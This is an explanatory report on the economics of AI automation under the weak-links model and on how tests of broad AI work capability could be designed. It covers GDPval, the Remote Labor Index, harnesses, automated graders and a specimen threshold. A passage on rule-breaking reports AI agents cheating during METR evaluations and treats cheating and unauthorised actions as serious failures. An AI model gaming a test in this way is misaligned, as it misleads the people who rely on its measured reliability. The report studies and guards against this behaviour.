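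### What unlimited output in some tasks is worth

The model makes it possible to calculate how much AI could add to output if it covered only part of the economy's work. Suppose AI makes the output of some tasks unlimited, and these tasks account for a share *s* of all costs. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, which leaves the fraction 1 − *s* of the original sum. Output therefore changes by the factor

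(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

This assumes that inputs to the other tasks don't change, so the workers and machines that AI replaces do nothing useful afterwards. If they all move to the remaining tasks instead and are just as productive there, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as many inputs, and total output rises by the same factor. Multiplying this gain by the earlier one changes the exponent from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). Jones and Tonetti's formula for labour that concentrates on fewer tasks has the same exponent.

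The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of costs AI covers | Inputs stay put, σ = 0.2 | Inputs move, σ = 0.2 | Inputs stay put, σ = 0.3 | Inputs move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.7 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2.4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 316 | 7.2 | 720 |

Jones's published figures match the columns in which inputs are not reallocated. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones calculates that replacing 50% of economic inputs would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2. The March draft by Jones and Tonetti instead assumes that AI replaces a third of inputs and that σ is 0.3. The draft reports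 a gain of 18%, although the formula gives almost 19%.

If the replaced workers and machines all moved to equally productive uses, the gain from covering half of all inputs would be 138% instead of 19%. Neither extreme is realistic. An accountant can retrain as an electrician but may never be as good at it, and an empty office building can't replace a nurse. The columns where inputs stay put are probably closer to the first few years after a sudden advance, and those where inputs move are closer to what happens over a generation. When AI covers 90% of costs, whether inputs move changes the result tenfold, while raising σ from 0.2 to 0.3 changes it by only about half.

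The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much breadth the economists' rapid scenario needs. With σ at 0.2, AI must cover 59% of costs to make the economy 25% larger if inputs stay in their current tasks, but only 16% if they move freely. AI that surpassed people at most tasks would cover far more than 16%. The economists must therefore expect slow adoption, trouble moving workers to other tasks, or much less than unlimited output from AI.

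### Two calibrations and three endings

The scenarios so far hold fixed the share of tasks that AI covers, but Jones and Tonetti also model how that share grows. In their model, automation raises output, firms spend part of the extra output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines, which makes it worthwhile to automate more tasks. This speeds up growth over time. They calibrate the model in two ways, one based on the whole US private business sector and the other on the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster. The table gives the results from the March draft.

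| | Like US business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |

In the first calibration, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at its current rate. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, contain newer simulations with slightly faster growth. The income gain in the first calibration rises from 13% to 15%, and growth in the computer-industry calibration reaches 13%, up from 9.6% in the draft.

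The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can eventually do everything, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite, around 2060 in the computer-industry calibration. Infinite income is impossible, so this result only means that the model no longer applies. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In an intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

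In the slower calibration, these three cases look the same for the next 75 years, so whether AI can ever do the last 3% of tasks would hardly affect anyone's income this century. In the faster calibration, it matters within about 35 years.

The slower calibration is also less pessimistic than its figures for 2060 suggest. Jones and Tonetti use Φ to measure how strongly growth feeds back on itself. If Φ is below 1, growth in the intermediate case settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. For US business as a whole, Φ is 0.95 and *n* is 1%, so growth would settle at 19% a year after a very slow transition. With a Φ of 0.90 it would settle at 9%, and at 1 or above it would explode. For the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. A long-run forecast this sensitive to Φ is not very reliable, although the forecast of a slow start is more robust.

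The model's measure of past automation is one of its weaker parts. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. For US business as a whole, the estimates rise from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The model's contrast between rapidly improving machines and slowly improving people would then largely disappear, at least for US business as a whole.

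### Models of explosive growth

Other economists have studied what happens if no weak-link tasks are left for people to do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate". In these models, machines produce the goods, including more machines, and the number of workers no longer limits output.

In the figures Jones and Tonetti use for investment, businesses invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and producing $1 of output a year takes $2.50 of capital. If machines do everything, investment adds 20%/2.5 = 8% to the capital stock each year, and the stock grows by 3% after wear. If research makes machines twice as productive, investment adds 16% and the stock grows by 11%. If it makes them four times as productive, the stock grows by 27%. But if a few essential tasks still need people, extra machines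 eventually add almost nothing to output, however productive they are.

According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or difficulty in making AI do what people want could prevent such growth. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model also allows for explosive growth when AI automates both production and research.

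These models conflict with Jones and Tonetti's less than the growth figures suggest. Both sides expect explosive growth if AI can do every task, and the weak-links model produces it too. They differ over how long the last tasks will take to automate. Even that difference may not be decisive, because growth could explode while some bottlenecks remain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) does not model this itself but reports that Tom Davidson and colleagues found it possible if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

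### Objections to the weak-links model

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, the scarce inputs will be things like energy. The blog therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation.

Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably still do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, partly on the grounds that the rise in METR's time horizons will carry over to physical work. METR's results give little support for this, since its horizons for operating a computer by sight are far shorter than those for software. Energy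 could also be as serious a weak link as labour if power plants take years to build, though investment can expand the energy supply more easily than the supply of people.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that new ideas improve machines at all tasks in proportion, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. As the other tasks become almost free, nearly all spending goes to the few not yet automated, so whoever automated one of those could earn a fortune. But a large reward does not guarantee a solution, and it won't help where the law or customers require a person to do the task.

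Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third input alongside people and machines. Companies could add more of them by investing in AI, so the slow growth of human labour would hold the economy back less. This helps only if digital workers can do the bottleneck tasks, so the suggestion again assumes breadth. Coey has not built such a model.

Another objection is that companies don't have to automate a weak link if they can reorganise the work so that they no longer need the task. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the example of warehouses, where robots would eliminate the need for shift schedules, management layers and buildings designed around people. In such a warehouse, it wouldn't matter if an AI system couldn't draw up a fair shift schedule.

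The history that Jones and Tonetti use can't rule this out. Their instructions to ChatGPT for the car industry asked only for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. That leaves out any task that companies stopped needing in between, as would happen if they reorganised. The model allows new procedures for an old task, such as replacing an ox and plough with a tractor, but the list of tasks never changes. However, reorganisation takes time. Factories and offices took decades to adapt to electricity and computers, which is one reason economists give for expecting slow growth.

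### More code, but not as much more software

Software development is a good place to look for weak links because AI is already strong at coding, one of its main tasks. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

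One would expect this if a release also needs tasks that AI speeds up less, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with users. Programmers may also have used AI to write more code for the same result, in which case coding activity overstates AI's contribution. Downloads did not rise similarly, which suggests that users' limited time for new software is another constraint.

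The study does not show how low σ is, however. If coding output rises to 2.8 times its old level and nothing else changes, the weak-links formula gives 30% more releases in any of these cases:

| Elasticity σ | Coding's share of the cost of a release |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 25% |

If σ equals one, unlimited coding would produce unlimited releases, but a 180% increase in coding would still produce only 30% more releases. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know coding's share of the cost of a release, or observe how releases change when coding activity rises much further. The 180% figure is also the largest increase found, so the typical gap between the increases in coding and releases may be smaller.

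### Which outcomes need near-complete breadth

Sustained explosive growth needs the most breadth. AI would have to do nearly every essential task in both production and research, including physical work, or companies would have to reorganise so that the remaining tasks were no longer essential. Superhuman programming and mathematics would not be enough. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and Jones concludes in his slides that unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. With σ at 0.2, the gain would be 0.5%.

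Growth like that in the economists' rapid scenario needs much less breadth. AI could produce it by covering between about a sixth and three fifths of costs, depending on how easily workers and machines move to other tasks. An AI company can earn a lot of money with even less breadth, as SemiAnalysis expects, if it sells to a few valuable sectors.

Replacing people in one occupation requires breadth within that occupation but not across the economy. Jones gives the example of radiologists, whom the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and when AI does part of a job, the remaining tasks can become more valuable. According to Jones, automating 75% of a worker's tasks can therefore raise wages, but wages fall if AI does the whole job, as self-driving cars may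 do for Uber drivers.

Some benefits could come from a few strong abilities and would barely appear in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that AI might speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and that longer, healthier lives could matter more than the economic gains. Medical research has weak links too, since promising drugs still have to be tested on people, but it doesn't require AI that can also do unrelated work such as rewiring a house.

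Harmful uses of AI may require the least breadth. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because breaking a single link can stop the whole chain. The essay gives the example of a criminal using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab, and such an AI could be useless at everything else.

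The production function implies that losing software can reduce output far more than adding software can raise it. If σ is 0.2 and inputs are not reallocated, unlimited software would raise output by 0.5%, while an attack that destroyed half of all software would reduce output by 6%, and one that destroyed nine tenths would reduce it by 73%. The real losses would probably be smaller and temporary, because people would find substitutes and restore backups. But an attacker needs AI to be strong at only one task, whereas large economic gains require AI that can do most of the other tasks as well.

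## How a broad threshold could be tested

Published success rates on paid work differ so much that the choice of test could decide whether a system counts as broadly capable. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, experienced workers accepted 60% of AI answers without edits, and more than 70% from the best models of the third quarter of 2025 on tasks of about an hour and a half. The Center for AI Safety ran newer models on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026, and the best one matched the professional on only 15.8% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, which is still well below the rate at which workers accepted much older models' answers on office tasks.

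### Why the success rates conflict

The models are about the same age, which makes the conflict worse. The rate of roughly 70% from Mertens and colleagues comes from models no newer than August 2025, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects.

The difference must come from the tasks, the form of the output, the quality required or the judges. GDPval, an OpenAI test, shares some features with each study and helps separate these causes.

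| | Written office tasks | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6,648 tasks from nearly all occupations, screened for suitability | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Output | Up to 700 words of text | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Complete projects, including 3D models, video and audio |
| Quality bar | Usable without edits | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as a professional's work |
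| Judges | Workers in the occupation, with no professional's version to compare | Experts in the occupation, comparing unlabelled versions | Trained evaluators, comparing the AI's version with the professional's |
| Best result in the original study | Above 70% | 47.6% | 2.5% |

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it covers the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. Half of the tasks take a professional four hours or more. Other experts in the occupation compare the AI's version with the professional's without being told which is which, although a model's style sometimes gives it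 away.

Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, with 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score, 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

Newer models do not always do better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval and ranks models on the Elo scale used in chess. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to winning 44% of direct comparisons. Astra did better than Sol on several of the firm's other tests of office work. It also took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may simply have done less work on each one.

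A GDPval score comes from graders comparing a model's work with a professional's, so 84.9% does not mean that the model can do 85% of the work in these occupations. If two equally good professionals competed and graders never declared a tie, each would win half of the comparisons, so a score of about 50% represents parity. The tasks also leave out work that requires talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. Each request contains the full context, which employees often have to find for themselves. When the GDPval team cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

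### What produces the gap

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The model was the same and both tests use a professional's work as the standard, so most of the 79-point gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. An agent on the Remote Labor Index often has to operate specialised design or video software and deliver a set of files that fit together. The two tests also ran the model with different software, which could explain part of the gap, but the Center for AI Safety gave the model ample time and tools on the Remote Labor Index.

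The quality bar explains much of the difference between GDPval and the written office tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic (about 3% as catastrophic). They judged 23% to be better than the professional's version after all, and the remaining 48% to be usable but weaker. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. If it lost the other 61% of comparisons, about 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 = 82% of its work was usable. Lowering the bar from "as good as the professional's" to "usable" would therefore roughly double GPT-5's success rate.

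Acceptance rates may also depend on whether judges have a professional's answer for comparison. Without one, they can easily miss omissions that the comparison would make obvious. This would raise acceptance rates in the MIT study relative to the other two, though none of the three studies measured the effect.

### Which tasks count, and how much

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution. For a finite list of tasks, this is

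*G* = Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is performance on task *i* and *q*ᵢ is that task's share of the total. The shares can matter more than the choice of model. If half of an employer's work resembled GDPval and half resembled the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 would score 46%. If nine tenths resembled GDPval, it would score 77%.

A designer could weight tasks by how often they occur, how long they take or how much they cost. Scale Labs, for example, also reports the total price of the projects an agent completes. Expensive projects dominate that total. Price is a sensible weight for estimating how much spending AI could replace, but a poor measure of how many different projects an agent can do.

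A weighted average, like any average, does not show where a system fails. In the first GDPval results, some occupations had low scores for every model, while the best models came close to parity in government and retail. A test of breadth therefore needs a minimum score for each group of tasks as well as an average.

The designer also needs to check that the list covers the abilities the work requires. The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, argues that the factor analysis described earlier is not enough. If every model lacks an ability, their scores do not differ because of it, and no factor appears. The group instead rates how much each task demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and various kinds of knowledge. By its criteria, nine of 14 benchmarks measured none of the abilities their designers claimed they measured.

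These ratings also help predict which tasks a model will get right, including kinds of task not used to build the prediction. The predictions scored 0.73 to 0.85 for 15 models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of successes from failures scores 1. All 15 came out before March 2025, so the method may work less well for current agents.

### Choosing the human comparison

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games described earlier, shows how much the comparison group matters. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, recruited about 500 members of the public as testers. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model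 with that score would fall far short of 100% but match the estimated human average.

Tests of paid work need a similar check. A second freelancer could do each project in the Remote Labor Index, and evaluators could compare the result with the first freelancer's work. If they accepted 70% of these second attempts, human performance on the test would be 70% rather than 100%.

Strict grading can also make a capable worker look weak. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts. A system that met each of ten unrelated criteria 89% of the time would also meet all ten in about 31% of attempts. The 31% score is hard to interpret without a human score under the same rule.

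### Software, instructions and budget

The software around a model, called a harness, controls what the model can remember, among other things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, compares two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condensing long conversations.

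| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra did better without any extra reasoning than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had seen the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with the two features. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

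The standard harness is better for comparing models because every developer faces the same conditions. An employer would buy the model with its developer's features, so a test for replacing workers should use those features and state the version. Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

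Instructions also affect scores. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's score on GDPval by 5 points by telling it to check its files before submitting them. With that instruction, it looked at images of its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%.

A test also needs a spending limit, preferably tied to the price of the human work. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, three quarters of the median freelancer's price. An employer has to consider cost, although someone who cares only about capability can ignore it.

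### Human help and rule-breaking

Reviewing AI output takes time that a success rate leaves out. On GDPval, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess the AI's version. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, keeps its work if it is good enough and otherwise does the task alone. GPT-5 takes about 5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, so the expected time is

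5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would slow the expert down. By the same formula, GPT-5.5, with a win rate of 84.9%, would make the work 2.3 times as fast if review takes as long as before. Even a model that never failed would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking its output. The calculation doesn't account for catastrophic errors that the reviewer misses.

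A threshold for assisting professionals can allow this kind of review, but a threshold for replacing them should either count the review as part of the system's cost or forbid any review that an employee's work would not get.

The rules must also cover cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose a system succeeds without cheating in 60 of 100 runs, cheats in 15 and fails in 25. Its success rate is 75% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 71% if the tester discards those runs. For a system that will work unsupervised, cheating should count as a failure, and perhaps as a serious one.

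### Keeping the tasks unseen

A published task can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well on it from memory or practice. Patwardhan and colleagues published the requests and reference files for the 220 GDPval tasks behind their main results, so developers can now train on them. Some of the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% could have come from such training, though it is impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

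Scale Labs keeps 230 of the 240 Remote Labor Index projects private and says that official scores use only those. But the published rates fit the full set better. GPT-5.5's 6.25% is exactly 15 out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that percentage. The ten public projects therefore appear to be included in the scores, and could change a score by at most about 4 percentage points.

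Private tasks also go out of date as work changes. Dhar and colleagues therefore favour drawing a new representative sample of tasks for each evaluation over keeping one permanent list. But a new sample may be harder or easier than the last, so testers need some people or older models to take both.

### Who does the grading

Human grading is slow. Each GDPval comparison took more than an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, testing one model takes at least 1,980 hours, close to a working year for one person. Testers would save a lot of time if an AI system could do the grading instead.

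The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge projects in the Remote Labor Index. The agent opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The center calibrated it on four earlier models, for which people and the agent both accepted about 3% of the projects, but the agent then failed badly on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
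| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

At least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were failures by human standards, even if it recognised all 15 of the model's successes. The judge ranked models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so it can still help to track progress, but it cannot show whether a system has crossed a fixed threshold.

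The Center explains that judging a project takes the same computer skills that agents lack. For example, a judge has to open and inspect GPT-5.5's crude 3D model to notice that the attractive bathroom picture did not come from it. The AI critic that reviewed the new agents' drafts may have made judging harder, because revising work to satisfy such a critic tends to remove the errors AI reviewers notice and leave those they miss.

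GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the grader's margin over chance would be about three quarters of the experts' margin. The grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with people less often when it assessed OpenAI's own stronger models.

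Testers could have people check everything the judge accepts and a random sample of what it rejects. For GPT-5.5, that might mean checking 43 acceptances and 40 of the 197 rejections, about a third of the usual work. A firm conclusion would require a larger sample, because even if people found no good work among those 40 rejections, the judge could still have missed up to 12 good projects, nearly as many as the 15 that people accepted.

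### How many runs a test needs

If a system fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance falls below 5% after 299 runs. About 300 runs without a failure are therefore enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. A test that allows any failures needs more runs.

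| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

A broad test needs about 300 runs for each kind of task, or about 6,000 runs for twenty kinds, such as scheduling, invoicing and writing reports. Spreading 300 runs over all twenty would leave 15 for each, and 15 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate for that kind of task is below 18%.

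The runs should also use different tasks. Running 60 tasks five times each produces 300 results, but if the system always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add no information about other tasks. Success on all 60 tasks then shows only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

Requiring a pass in every family makes the test hard even for good systems. If a system has an independent 95% chance of passing each of the twenty families' tests, it passes all twenty only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To pass all twenty 95% of the time, it needs a 99.7% chance in each. If each family's test allows no failures in 299 runs, reaching that chance requires a true failure rate of about one in 117,000, far lower than the 1% the test is meant to establish.

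The risk of passing an inadequate system does not grow in the same way. A system that fails at least 1% of the time in any one family has at most a 5% chance of passing that family's test, and therefore of passing overall. Designers thus have no statistical need to make each family's test stricter as they add families. They can allow a few failures and use more runs, which gives good systems a better chance of passing.

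Running a test more times does not make up for unreliable graders. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, so no number of comparisons could show that a system falls short of professional quality in less than 1% of cases. A 1% limit makes sense only for errors that graders can identify consistently, such as paying the wrong supplier. A practical test needs one limit for ordinary quality and a much stricter one for serious errors.

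### A specimen threshold for a remote office worker

The threshold below is an illustration, not an established standard. It is meant to help an employer determine whether one AI system can replace a remote office administrator without needing more supervision than the administrator did. Another designer could reasonably choose different numbers.

| Choice | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Twenty families that cover 95% of administrators' working hours, with 300 different tasks in each, including vague requests and tasks that require contacting colleagues |
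| Weights | None, because the system must pass every family |
| Human comparison | Administrators with one to three years' experience do 50 tasks in each family under the same conditions |
| Quality bar | Two managers, who do not know who did the work, would accept it without edits, and a third decides if they disagree |
| Required quality | At least 252 of 300 outputs accepted in every family |
| Serious errors | At most one in all 6,000 runs, counting wrong payments, leaked personal data, unauthorised actions and cheating |
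| Tools and budget | The product as sold, ordinary office software, the employee's deadlines, and no more than half the employee's wage cost per task |
| Human help | Colleagues answer questions as they would for an employee, but nobody corrects the work |
| Unseen tasks | Employers write new tasks after the system's release and keep them secret until the test is over |

Meeting the quality rule shows with 95% confidence that managers would accept more than 80% of a system's work in each family. A system with a true acceptance rate of 90% in every family would meet the rule in all twenty about 99% of the time, but at 85% it would do this only about once in a thousand attempts. The designers can use the administrators' results to check whether the bar is reasonable. If managers accept less than 80% of the administrators' work in a family, the designers should revise its tasks or grading instructions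 before testing the AI.

One serious error in 6,000 runs shows that the overall rate is below one in a thousand. At that rate, an administrator who handles 2,000 tasks a year could make up to two serious errors a year, which might be too many if one empties a bank account. The errors could also be concentrated in one family of tasks. If the single error occurred in the 300 payment tasks, the failure rate for payments could be as high as 1.6%.

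The test would be expensive. If each judgment takes an hour, grading 6,000 outputs twice requires 12,000 hours, almost six years of full-time work for one person. Members of an industry group could share that cost, but hardly any employer would pay it alone. The developer might also update the product before the grading finished, and even a change to the harness could make the result out of date.

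Testing separate tasks also leaves out much of what an employee does over several months, such as remembering a client's preferences, noticing that last week's report was wrong and learning from complaints. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase test could cover part of this, since it uses multi-week projects with linked tasks and thousands of files. But 300 such projects in each family would cost far more than the specimen test, so an employer would probably have to rely on a supervised trial, which would give far fewer chances to observe rare errors.
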